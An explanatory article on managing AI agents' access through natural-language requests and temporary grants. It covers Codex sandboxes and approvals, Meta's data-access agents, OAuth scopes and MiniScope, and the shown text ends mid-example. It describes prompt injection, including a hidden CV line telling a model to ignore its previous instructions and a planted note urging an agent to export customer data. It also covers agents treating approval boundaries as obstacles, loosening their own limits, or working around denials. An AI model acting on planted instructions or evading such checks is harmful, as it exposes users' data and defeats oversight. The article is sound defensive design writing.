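# Access management for AI agents that request permissions in natural language and receive temporary rights

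## What is an access request, and why do AI agents need a different kind?

Access management for AI agents is the practice of controlling which data an AI agent can read, which programs it can run and which outside services it can use. In one approach, the agent starts a task with few rights and asks in ordinary language for each additional right it needs. A person, a set of rules or another AI model decides on each request. An approved request gives the agent a narrow right that expires automatically after minutes or hours. Some companies already manage their human administrators' access in much the same way, and the underlying idea predates that practice.

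### Agents, permissions and grants

In this field, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as commands, databases or web services. The model cannot open a file by itself. It produces text, including structured calls such as an instruction to read a named file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model sees a list of tools and writes a call, the host software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next call. The host software, called the harness, can also refuse to run a call, which makes it an obvious place to control access.

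A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources. Reading a file and writing to it take separate permissions, a distinction Saltzer and Schroeder drew in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A grant is the set of permissions an agent holds for one task, with their conditions and time limit. Its scope is the operations and resources it covers. An approval is the decision to give a grant. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use the word for express confirmation by a user or appointed reviewer that the agent may do something sensitive or that its grant may be expanded.

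Having a tool doesn't give an agent permission to use it. A harness may list a mail tool among the agent's options even though the agent isn't permitted to mail anyone. Security engineers also separate authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines what the asker may do, so an agent can prove its identity and still be denied permission.

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the rights its task requires. *What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM explainer (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), points out that people tend to apply this principle to the scope of rights and forget about their duration. Its example is an administrator who needs a certain database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. Rights held like this, whether or not a task needs them, are called standing access. Just-in-time access instead grants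 rights when a task needs them and removes them afterwards. This mainly protects against theft and misuse. A thief who steals the administrator's password under standing access also gets the database, while under just-in-time access the thief usually gets an ordinary account and must still pass a further check. IBM's incident responders found abuse of valid accounts in 32% of the cases they handled in the preceding year. IBM sells just-in-time products and so has an interest in this figure, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

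### Five steps, with one example

Suppose a company's nightly sales report failed, and a manager asks an agent to find out why. The agent can see only the list of scheduled jobs. To answer, it needs to read the log of last night's job and the database table of orders that the job uses to build the report. Half an hour of access should be enough.

1. **Request.** The agent sends an access request, a message asking for permissions it does not hold: read access to that one log and that one table, for 30 minutes. The message includes a justification, the part that explains the need. Here the agent might write that the job stopped partway, that the log should contain the error, and that the table will show whether the input was at fault.
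2. **Decision.** An approver accepts or refuses. The approver could be the engineer on duty, a rule engine that compares the request with fixed conditions, or a reviewing model, meaning a language model separate from the agent. An automatic approver that cannot settle the matter can pass it to a person, a step known as escalation.
3. **Grant.** Software turns the approval into a grant: two read permissions, tied to this agent and this task, with an end time. The agent or its harness often receives them as a token, a signed digital credential that states what its holder may do and until when.
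4. **Enforcement.** The harness, the database or both check each call against the grant. Reading the orders table works. Deleting a row from it fails, and so does reading the salaries table, however good the agent's reasons may be.
5. **Expiry.** After 30 minutes the permissions lapse without anyone having to remember them. If the agent finishes early, or starts behaving oddly, someone can withdraw the grant sooner, which is revocation.

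Badman and Kosinski describe nearly the same sequence for just-in-time systems in general. In their version, the system also checks the requester's identity before the decision and logs everything the requester does with the new rights.

Natural language matters in the first two steps, but from the third onwards the process should run on exact rules, because a database cannot check a query against a prose description of intent. A grant also covers only what it names. Zhou and Zhang stress that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so the agent that may read the orders table still needs another permission before it can mail ten rows to an outside consultant.

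### Where the idea came from

Early computer systems stored rights as a table of subjects, objects and operations. When a program asked to open a file, the system opened it only if the table had a matching entry. Large organisations could not maintain such tables person by person, so they adopted role-based access control, which was easier to administer. *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1997) describes a system in which permissions attach to roles and users acquire them by becoming members of a role. An agent in the role of "sales analyst" could read last night's log and the orders table without making a request, but it could also read every other sales table for as long as it held the role.

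In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) proposed an alternative modelled on paper forms. A clerk who signs a sales order takes responsibility, and the signature permits certain actions on that order for a limited period. Thomas and Sandhu wanted software to similarly switch permissions on and off as a task progressed. Otherwise, they argued, systems turn permissions on too early or too late and leave them on long after the work has ended.

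They wrote the difference as two formulas. In the older view a permission is a combination of a subject, an object and an action:

P ⊆ S × O × A

Task-based authorization adds two more terms, a usage or validity count U and the particular authorization step AS that switched the permission on:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

In the sales example, the older system would record that the agent may read the orders table. The task-based system would record that the agent may read it at most, say, twenty times under this morning's approval for this task. Each use lowers the count, and when it reaches zero, the system deactivates the permission. An administrator can also suspend an authorization and reinstate it later. Thomas and Sandhu described "just-in-time need-to-do permissions" in 1997, well before such products were common, but their paper is conceptual and leaves the policy languages and enforcement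 for later work.

Microsoft, among others, built a working version for human administrators. iTnews' *Microsoft automates cloud access management for engineers* traces that system, Lockbox, to a 3 a.m. alarm in early 2010. Raj Rajagopalan, an engineer in his first week on call for Office 365, needed to reboot a customer's systems but didn't have permission. The operations staff he phoned didn't have it either until the incident manager agreed. Lockbox reduced engineers to base-level access and let them raise it temporarily on demand, with abnormal requests going to a manager. The rules in Microsoft's later documentation are stricter. An engineer must meet the eligibility requirements for a service team account, belong to the right role, keep within a maximum time, give a legitimate business justification, stay within the scope of the job and get a manager's approval, and the access ends when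 the time is up.

### What changes when the requester is an agent

Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that sixty years of access-control design rest on one assumption, that trusted code determines which requests a system will make. A payroll program, for example, reads the same tables each month because a programmer wrote those queries into it, so someone can list the rights the code needs and assign exactly those. There is no such list for an agent, because the user states a goal and the model chooses the tools, their order and their arguments, then revises these choices as results come in.

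In the sales report example, suppose the agent reads the job log and finds that the job failed because last night's exchange-rate table arrived empty. It now needs to look at a third resource, which nobody could have named with confidence that morning. An administrator who grants everything the agent might need in order to avoid a second request has gone back to standing access.

Wei and Xiong's claim holds for earlier software, but it is too broad as a claim about all earlier systems. Rajagopalan was also choosing his own plan at 3 a.m., and Lockbox exists because nobody can list in advance what an engineer will need during an outage. In the just-in-time systems that Badman and Kosinski describe, a person usually writes a justification and can often wait for a human decision. For a service account (an account that a program uses), a policy usually fixes the justification and time frame beforehand,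 since a program may ask thousands of times a day. An agent fits neither arrangement well because it uses discretion much as an engineer does, but works at close to a program's speed. Nobody can write its justification beforehand because nobody yet knows its plan, and a manager who must read every request will hold it up. The agent therefore has to write its own request when it needs access, and the approver has to be able to judge a reason it has not seen before.

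An agent's freedom to choose how it does a task creates another difficulty, because two plans for the same task can need very different rights. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that prepares a report from approved records on local machines with one that retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Similarly, an agent investigating the failed sales report could read one log and one table, or it could copy the log and the whole sales database to an outside service that searches for anomalies. Either plan might find the fault, but the second needs read access to every sales table and permission to send company data elsewhere.

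The second plan requires each of those extra rights, so an approver who asks only whether the agent needs a permission for what it is doing would correctly answer yes and approve them all. Wei and Xiong conclude that least privilege has to apply to the plan, not to each individual call. For the same reason, some researchers try to steer agents towards plans that need fewer rights.

In practice, people commonly just share their own passwords and keys with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, which Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in August 2026. Drawing on public comments and conversations with industry, they also report that just-in-time access is not yet universal even for existing systems, and that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, sometimes picking up forgotten credentials on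 the way. Wei and Xiong cite a count of 7,973 live remote servers that offered tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to services. About 41% of them exposed those tools with no authentication. An agent has no reason to request access to these exposed tools, because it can already call them.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Two security problems recur wherever agents hold rights. The older one is the confused deputy, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of a user who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so it had permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory.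 Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both its own permission and its user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file.

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases can reliably defend against the comparable attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text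 from all the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

He also passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is severe in the sales example. If the orders table includes notes that customers typed at checkout, an agent that has read it should hold only a customer's rights. Customers may not read the job log, so the agent could not continue the diagnosis.

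A narrow grant is a milder measure that still limits the damage. Suppose an attacker writes one of those notes to look like a message from the IT department, with an instruction for whoever is repairing the report to export the customer list. For the rest of its 30 minutes, the agent can read only one log and one table, so it cannot open the customer list or send anything out. But the note can still lead the agent to request those rights. The approver will then receive a well-phrased request from a genuine agent on a genuine task, with a justification that originated in the attacker's text.

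## How is an agent made to ask, and what must its request say?

Instructions alone can't guarantee that an agent will ask for access. A developer can add a line such as "get permission before you open anything outside this folder", and the agent will often comply, but nothing enforces that line any more than the other text the model reads. In a long session the agent may lose track of it or misjudge whether it applies, and a planted note may contradict it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) also points out that OpenAI optimizes its coding agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

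Systems built around access requests use ordinary software to block every operation that nobody has allowed. The agent can get past this block only by making a request, so if it forgets to ask, it doesn't get access. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended blocking by default in 1975, under the name "fail-safe defaults".

### A boundary, and a rule for asking at it

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes two separate controls. The sandbox is a restricted environment that fixes which files the agent can change and whether its commands can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going further. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same division and assign the first control to the operating system, so that the limits hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

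In September 2026 OpenAI still recommended a mode called "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode Codex can read and edit files in its workspace, normally the project folder the user has opened, and can run routine local commands there. It must ask before it uses the internet or edits files elsewhere. Any program that Codex starts inherits the same limits, so a test script can't open a network connection that Codex couldn't. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a few folders inside the workspace stay read-only. One is `.codex`, which can hold the agent's settings. If the agent could edit that folder, it could loosen its own limits.

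How easily an agent can get around a block depends on where the block sits in the system. Developers can attach a script, called a hook, that inspects a tool call before it runs and can deny it. OpenAI's *Hooks* warns against treating such a script as a complete boundary, because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The script also misses some shell commands and all web searches. A harness that only checks named tools leaves these gaps, whereas an operating-system sandbox checks what a process tries to do, whichever tool started it.

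The two controls combine in several ways, and only some of them produce an agent that asks:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | What Codex does at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Can write in the workspace | On request | Asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network |
| Read-only | On request | Asks before editing files, running commands or using the network |
| Read-only | Never | Cannot cross it and cannot ask |
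| None ("full access") | Never | There is no boundary, so Codex has nothing to ask for |

By default, most of an agent's actions stay within its sandbox and need no approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The proportions depend on the kind of work and how restrictive the sandbox is. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI now lets users send such requests to a reviewing model instead, without changing the sandbox's limits.

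Codex's default boundary mainly restricts writing and network use. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for programs that embed Codex, both the read-only and the workspace-writing sandbox allow full read access by default. If the salaries in the sales-report example were in a spreadsheet on the same machine, Codex could open the file without requesting permission, though its commands could not send the file over the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, that can also deny reads. An administrator could make a project folder writable but block Codex from reading any file in it whose name ends in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

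For outside services, whether an agent asks for approval depends partly on how the tool is labelled. Codex always asks before calling a tool labelled as destructive. This works if the tool's author labelled it honestly, but a tool that deletes records without carrying the label might not trigger a request.

Users can also weaken the sandbox themselves. A user tired of interruptions can write a rule that lets every command with a given beginning run outside it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed all commands that begin with `python`, which covers any program the agent can write in that language. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules instead, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. *Running Codex safely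 at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requirements that administrators set for the company's own staff, who can't override them. These requirements permit expected web destinations, block some others, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Getting a blocked agent to ask

A blocked agent will ask for permission only if it recognises that someone could lift the limit. *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026), written by an OpenAI developer, documents a case where Codex didn't recognise this. The test asked Codex to build a small program in an empty folder and install one outside library. The sandbox had cut off the network, so the download failed with an error saying an address could not be found. A broken internet connection produces the same error, so Codex could mistake the block for a temporary fault and stop without asking anyone.

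The fix was to revise the instructions so that they list likely sandbox-related network errors, including failed downloads, among the reasons to request approval. After the change, daniel-oai reported that the same task was "more likely" to produce a request, but gave no success rates. If the harness can produce a refusal message that names the sandbox as the cause, the model would have less to guess.

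The same instructions set out how to ask. When an important command fails because of the sandbox, Codex should run it again with a parameter that marks it for execution outside, and fill in a field called `justification`. It should not write to the user first, and it should not use other tools to get around the approval. (OpenAI calls this "escalation", which elsewhere usually means passing a decision to a person.)

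The instructions also tell Codex to seek approval for destructive actions, such as deleting files, that the user didn't explicitly request. But the default sandbox lets Codex edit and delete files in most of the workspace without approval, so whether it asks there depends entirely on whether it follows the instruction.

### What Codex submits, and how far an approval reaches

A Codex request to run a command always includes identifiers for the conversation and the turn, which is the work that follows one user message. Nearly everything else is optional, including the command, the folder it will run in, a proposed rule for similar commands, and the reason. A request for network access can include the destination and protocol instead, and OpenAI advises developers to show users a network-specific prompt because the command itself may not be informative. An experimental field lists extra sandbox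 permissions that the command needs. The reason is also optional in a request to change files. Scripts that decide on requests automatically likewise receive a readable reason only when Codex has one.

The instructions to the model are stricter than the format. They require Codex to supply a justification, but they define it as a short question asking whether the user wants to allow the action. In their example, the question is whether the user wants to download and install dependencies for the project. A programmer who has just requested a new feature can probably infer the reason, but a security officer who sees only that question learns what will happen and almost nothing about why.

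A sample request from February 2026, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex source code, has the same weakness. Codex was trying to create an empty file outside its workspace. In the reason field, it asked whether to allow creating the file at that location, which restates the command in plainer words. It also proposed a lasting rule for commands beginning `install -D`. An approver who accepted that rule would have allowed far more than the one file described in the reason, since the same command can put files in many other places.

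The approver's answer determines how far the permission reaches:

| Answer | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The proposed command or file change | Once |
| Accept for session | That type of action | The rest of the session |
| Accept with a rule | Commands with the same beginning | Future sessions too |
| Grant listed permissions | The named folders or network access | The current turn, or the session if the approver chooses |
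| Decline or cancel | Nothing | Not applicable |

The fourth row comes from a tool that OpenAI added in March 2026. It lets Codex ask for more permissions in the middle of a turn, where previously Codex depended on a fixed policy for the session (Mousseau, 2026, *Add request permissions tool*). The approver can allow part of what Codex asked for. If Codex requests write access to two folders and the approver allows only one, Codex can use that folder for later commands in the same turn without asking again, but the other stays closed. This is closer to a grant in the sense used here than approval of a single command is, and it saves the approver from answering the same question repeatedly.

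Codex combines simultaneous network requests for the same host, protocol and port, so one answer can release several waiting commands. A request for a different port on the same host requires a separate answer. None of these approvals expires after a set number of minutes, so an approval "for the session" may last fifteen minutes or a whole working day.

A refusal needs instructions too, or the agent may look for another way to get the same result. When Codex's reviewing model denies an action, Codex receives an explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue with a materially safer alternative, but otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The user can override the denial only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing model may refuse it again.

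### The parts of a useful request

Codex can manage with thin requests because the approver is often the person who set the task and is watching the screen. The sales-report agent may have to ask a database owner who has never heard of the failed job. That owner needs six things from the request, and a Codex request supplies only some of them:

| Part | What the approver learns | In a Codex request |
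|---|---|---|
| Resource | Which file, table or service the agent wants | Usually clear from the command, path or host |
| Operation | Whether it will read, change, delete or send | Often has to be worked out from the command |
| Task | What the user asked the agent to do | Not stated, though identifiers link to the conversation |
| Reason | Why the task needs this resource | Optional, and often a restatement of the action |
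| Duration | When the access can end | Left to the approver's choice of answer |
| Narrower options tried | Why less access would not do | No field |

The task and the reason are easy to confuse. The task is what the manager asked for, such as "Find out why last night's report failed," and an approver can confirm it against the manager's own message. The reason is the agent's claim about how the resource will help, such as "The log should contain the error." The harness should copy the task from the manager's message rather than let the agent paraphrase it, because an agent that has read a planted note may describe a task the manager never asked for. Deciding how far to believe the reason is harder, but a specific reason at least gives the approver something to check.

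The last part is the one that requests most often lack, and writing it can change what the agent asks for. Here is the sales-report request with all six parts:

> **Resource:** The log of last night's run of the sales-report job, and the orders table in the sales database
>
> **Operation:** Read only, without copying out or sending any data
>
> **Task:** The sales manager asked this morning, "Find out why last night's report failed."
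>
> **Reason:** The job list shows that the run stopped partway but gives no error message. The log should contain the error. The job builds the report from the orders table, so the table will show whether last night's orders were missing or malformed.
>
> **Duration:** 30 minutes or until I report the cause, whichever is sooner
>
> **Narrower options tried:** I checked the job list, which gives only start times and status. The log alone may be enough, so you could approve only the log now, and I will ask for the orders table only if the error points to it.

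That final offer is useful because the orders table includes customers' notes and the log probably doesn't. The owner can approve half the request and lose very little time. If the exchange-rate table had arrived empty, the agent would never need the orders table.

Software will enforce only the resources, the operation and the time limit in the request. The agent's promise not to send data anywhere is reliable only if the agent has no permission to send data.

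A long form takes the agent time to write and the approver time to read. The full version makes sense for data that belongs to someone else. For trivial requests, such as one about a temporary folder, a wider sandbox is usually better. OpenAI likewise recommends adjusting the boundary when too many mundane actions need review.

### Meta's data warehouse

Codex mostly asks the person it is working for. At Meta, the data often belongs to another team, so the company built agents for both requesters and data owners. Meta's data warehouse, which it described in August 2025, holds tables, the pipelines that fill them and the dashboards that use them. In the past, engineers found data by asking teammates or reading other people's code, and owners approved people from closely related teams. As AI systems began to draw on data from distant parts of the company, these informal decisions became difficult,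 and staff spent more time obtaining and managing access.

A data-user agent helps employees who need data. It consists of three specialised sub-agents and a triage agent that coordinates them.

The first looks for alternatives. It may suggest a less restricted table, rewrite the employee's query to leave out restricted columns, or point to an existing analysis. Someone investigating the failed sales report might learn, for example, that an open table of daily order counts shows whether last night's orders arrived. Meta notes that knowledge of such alternatives often stays hidden within teams.

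The second sub-agent allows low-risk exploration. People deciding whether a table is useful often need only a small part of it, so the system can show them that part without opening the rest. The third drafts a permission request and negotiates with the owner's agent. If the first two succeed, the employee may not need a full request.

The data-owner agent has a sub-agent that handles incoming requests, which Meta compares to a junior engineer on the owner's team. This sub-agent follows a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written guide that the owner supplies and usually bases on existing rules. A second sub-agent sets up access rules for the team in advance. Meta presents the warehouse to language models as text, organized much like nested folders, and the SOP is one of the items they can read.

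The requester's agent and the owner's agent both use the SOP. This should reduce hopeless requests, because the requester's agent can check what the owner will accept. But it can also tailor its explanation to what the owner's agent checks for. Human applicants who read the rules first pose the same problem, but a language model can produce a fitting explanation in seconds.

#### Stated and inferred intention

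Meta uses the word "intention" for the business need behind a request, and its system handles two kinds. An explicit intention comes from the employee, who can take on a role in a data tool to indicate the current task. A role describes standard needs well but gives little information about an unusual one, such as a one-off investigation across three teams.

In those cases the system infers an implicit intention from the employee's recent activity. Meta's example is an employee woken at midnight to deal with a failed pipeline. If that person opens a data table soon afterwards, the access is probably for the repair.

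An inferred justification is better evidence in one respect, because an incident report that existed before the request is harder to tailor to the approver than a sentence written for the purpose. But an inferred justification is also less precise. The engineer repairing a pipeline at midnight might open an unrelated table out of curiosity, and the incident would seem to justify that access too. An AI agent's recent activity also consists of its own tool calls, so if planted text has already misled the agent, those calls may support the wrong justification.

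#### One request from start to finish

Meta explains the full process through a feature called partial data preview, which handles the low-risk exploration. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An employee's query meets a restriction. The system knows who is asking and for what, so it can collect the relevant background automatically.
2. The data-user agent looks up the employee's profile and recent activity, including code changes, tasks, posts, incident reports, dashboards and documents.
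3. From these and the form of the query, the agent works out the likely intention and calls the data-owner agent. A query that takes an average or a random sample exposes less than one that lists every row, so the system takes the query's form into account.
4. The data-owner agent identifies the tables involved and fetches their summaries, column descriptions and the owner's SOP. A language model then produces a decision with its reasons.
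5. A separate check, based on fixed rules, compares the decision with a calculated level of risk. The system stores the decision and the steps that led to it, so that owners can review them.

Two limits apply regardless of the models' output. One is a daily data budget, which Meta sets for each employee based on how much data that person typically accesses. Meta calls this budget its first line of defence. The other is the rule-based risk check, which guards against attacks on the agents and against their malfunctions.

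Ten previews may each look harmless but together expose most of a table. The daily budget caps the total, even if the owner's agent approves every request. Because the budget refreshes each day, a patient thief could still collect data slowly, but the limit gives people more time to notice. The budget is also based on past use, so an employee who has always read large amounts of data gets a large budget, even if that use was unreasonable.

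#### What Meta has reported

Meta built its test set from real past requests. For each request, it matched the employee's activity and profile with the queries that person ran. It runs the agents on this set every day, measuring accuracy, recall and other metrics to catch any decline in performance. Data owners can also inspect the agents' decisions and send corrections, which Meta uses to update the tests.

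Meta published no results from these tests, such as accuracy, recall, the number of requests, or how often owners overturned the decisions. Daily testing is good practice, but without results, outsiders can't tell how often the system wrongly approves requests. Past requests are also an imperfect guide to later ones, because once agents draft most requests, the owner's agent will be reading a different kind of prose from what Meta tested it on.

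In August 2025, a person still oversaw the sub-agent that writes and negotiates permission requests, though Meta expected such agents to work more independently over time. The requester was still typically a human employee helped by an agent. Meta listed support for agents that access data on an employee's behalf as future work.

By June 2026 the company was presenting a design for that situation. Mangtani (2026) lists several layers of control in the abstract of a conference talk, *Data Governance in the World of Agents*. One is AccessMate, which she describes briefly as "zero-standing-permissions access triage and least-privilege fallback". The first half suggests that an agent starts with no lasting rights and that AccessMate sorts its requests for access. The fallback is presumably narrower access for when the agent can't have what it asked for, though Mangtani doesn't explain the mechanism.

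The layers around AccessMate address problems that a well-written request can't solve. One gives each agent an identity distinct from its user's, so that records show which of them acted. Another checks access at each query, taking the data's classification into account. Others confine data to separately encrypted domains, restrict the code that agents write and run, and keep an agent's inputs, tools and outputs within one governed environment. One failure Mangtani wants to prevent is entitlement creep, the gradual build-up of rights that nobody removes. She gives no figures for AccessMate, so its error rate is unknown, like that of the 2025 system.

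## How does a request in words become a permission that software can enforce?

When a user tells an agent to send a summary to Alice, the request specifies an action, a document and a recipient. The mail service probably offers only a permission such as "may send mail", which covers any message to anyone. With that permission, the agent could also send the summary to someone else or email the payroll to Alice.

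### What an OAuth scope leaves out

Most web services manage such permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets an outside application use someone's account without receiving the password. The user logs in at the service and agrees to a list of scopes, and the application receives a token. Each scope is a label that the service's developers attach to a set of methods, the operations that outside programs can call.

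In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting gap as one between operators and operands. In "transfer $100 to Bob", the operator is the transfer and the operands are the amount and the recipient. An OAuth scope covers only the operator. The bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but it doesn't know that the user meant one payment of $100 to Bob, or what the payment was for.

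More detailed scopes help only to a limited extent. A user with 200 contacts and 50 documents would need 10,000 mail scopes just to cover sending each document to each contact. Some values also aren't known yet when the user gives permission. If the task is to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance", nobody can write the amount into a scope until the agent has read the balance.

Agent software often leaves the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit in which common agent frameworks, by default, controlled which tools an agent had but didn't authorize each call. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege should also apply to a call's arguments (here, Alice's address and the summary), to the output returned to the model, and to the authority an agent passes to a sub-agent.

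Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, published in 2023), an extension to OAuth, lets an authorization request include structured details with specific values. A mail request could then specify Alice and the summary. This may be enough for one message to one known person, provided the mail service enforces the details. Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user approves, and that the standard has no way to represent a task made up of several calls. An agent that makes twelve calls would need twelve sets of details, so the user would again have to confirm every step. The standard also doesn't specify how to turn a sentence into structured details.

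### A test for the translation

A translation can go wrong in two places. The written policy may not match what the user meant, or the credentials may allow more than the written policy. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for the second problem: every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy. In symbols:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, here "send summary S to Alice". M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of all effects the agent can produce under those controls. The mapping α translates these effects into the policy's terms, so a call to the mail service becomes an action, a recipient and the message content. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

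Suppose the system records the policy correctly but then issues an ordinary token for sending mail. The two sides are:

⟦P⟧ = {(send, Alice, S)}

α(E(M(P))) = {(send, Alice, S), (send, Bob, S), (send, Alice, payroll), …}

The message to Bob is in the lower set but not in the upper one, so the condition fails. The token is genuine and the mail service validates it correctly, but the service never received the restriction on recipients. The condition concerns what the controls allow, so it fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. A test with a well-behaved agent would therefore miss the fault.

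One remedy is to check each message's recipient and content against the policy before it reaches the mail service. This reduces the lower set to the one permitted message. If the user wants Alice to receive it only once, the policy has to cover sequences of actions, because a check on each message alone would let an identical second message through.

The condition limits only what a system allows, so a system that blocks everything satisfies it. Designers therefore also have to measure how much permitted work gets through.

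If α treats Alice's address as reaching only Alice when it is a mailing list that includes Bob, the check will approve the wrong message. Zhou and Zhang therefore require α to count too many effects rather than too few. Software can verify the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions also use a sufficiently simple formal language and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list what each tool can read, change and send, and to whom. Developers would have to keep these up to date, since a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without any change to its name or arguments.

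### Four ways to get from words to limits

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed converting users' instructions into structured permission languages that software can read and people can audit. They distinguished limits on tasks from limits on resources. Four later systems start from different material and use a model at different points:

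| Method | Starts from | Produces | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the task to scopes | The user's words and the scopes the agent wants | A yes or no for each scope | Makes the decision |
| Cover a plan | The calls the agent plans to make | The cheapest set of scopes that allows them | Writes the plan |
| Translate a description | A sentence about the access wanted | A permission on a named resource | Drafts the permission |
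| Derive the calls | The complete task | Rules for each call and its values | Turns the task into code |

#### Matching a task to existing scopes

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Cisco in which a trusted proxy sends the user's prompt to both the agent and the authorization server, which issues tokens. When the agent requests scopes, the server compares them with the user's original prompt, which the agent could not have rewritten.

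In the paper's example, a user wants a list of search services in a cloud account. The agent asks for permission to list both the services and the account's subscriptions. A conventional server would grant both permissions if an administrator had put them on the agent's list of allowable scopes, but the matcher should refuse the one for subscriptions.

The Cisco researchers tried two matchers. In the first, a model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. Software converts this description and those of all the available tools into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The matcher approves the requested tool if its embedding is the closest to the ideal tool's and close enough to it. The second matcher gives a model the task and the requested tool's name and description, and asks whether the tool is suitable.

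To test them, the team built a dataset called ASTRA from the tools of 12 public servers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools without asking for them directly. The team then added unsuitable requests, 80% of them for tools from the same server as the right one. GPT-4o also did the matching. On the test portion the results were:

| Tools needed | Matcher | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
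|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embeddings | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Direct question | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Direct question | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Direct question | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of approved tools that were right, and recall is the share of needed tools that the matcher approved. With three-tool tasks, 19% of the approvals were wrong and the matcher refused 43% of the tools the agent needed. Losing any one of the three tools can stop the task. If the refusals were independent, only 0.57³, or about 19%, of the tasks would keep all three. El Helou and colleagues found a cumulative false negative rate of 0.78, close to the 0.81 that this calculation predicts.

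The wording of the task had a large effect on recall. On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks often list the actions one by one, recall for three tools was 0.86. The matcher also judged each tool separately, which may have made it harder to see why a task needed a particular combination. A newer model might well do better. But the researchers picked the unsuitable tools at random, while an attacker would pick one that sounded plausible.

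Even a perfect matcher wouldn't limit whom the agent can email. It would correctly match a request to send Alice a summary to the scope for sending mail, but the resulting token would also let the agent email Bob.

#### Finding the smallest set that covers a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model only to plan. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, ordinary software calculates which OAuth scopes to request, and the user approves any new scopes. A checker between the agent and the services then inspects every call and prevents the agent from accessing the user's real credentials.

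MiniScope first builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's public documentation. Scope A sits below scope B if B allows every method that A allows, and more. Scope names don't reliably show this order. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but allows fewer methods. For 24 of Calendar's 37 methods, more than one route through the hierarchy can authorize the call, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access in total than choosing scopes for the whole plan at once.

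MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each scope v, the variable x(v) is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for every planned call, counting only the scopes that allow that call

By default, the weight of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If the agent already holds some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and minimizes the total weight of the scopes it adds.

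Suppose the company in the sales-report example runs a data platform with three scopes:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Job viewer | Read log, list schedules | 2 |
| Sales reader | Read orders, read prices | 2 |
| Report maintainer | Read log, read orders, delete run | 3 |

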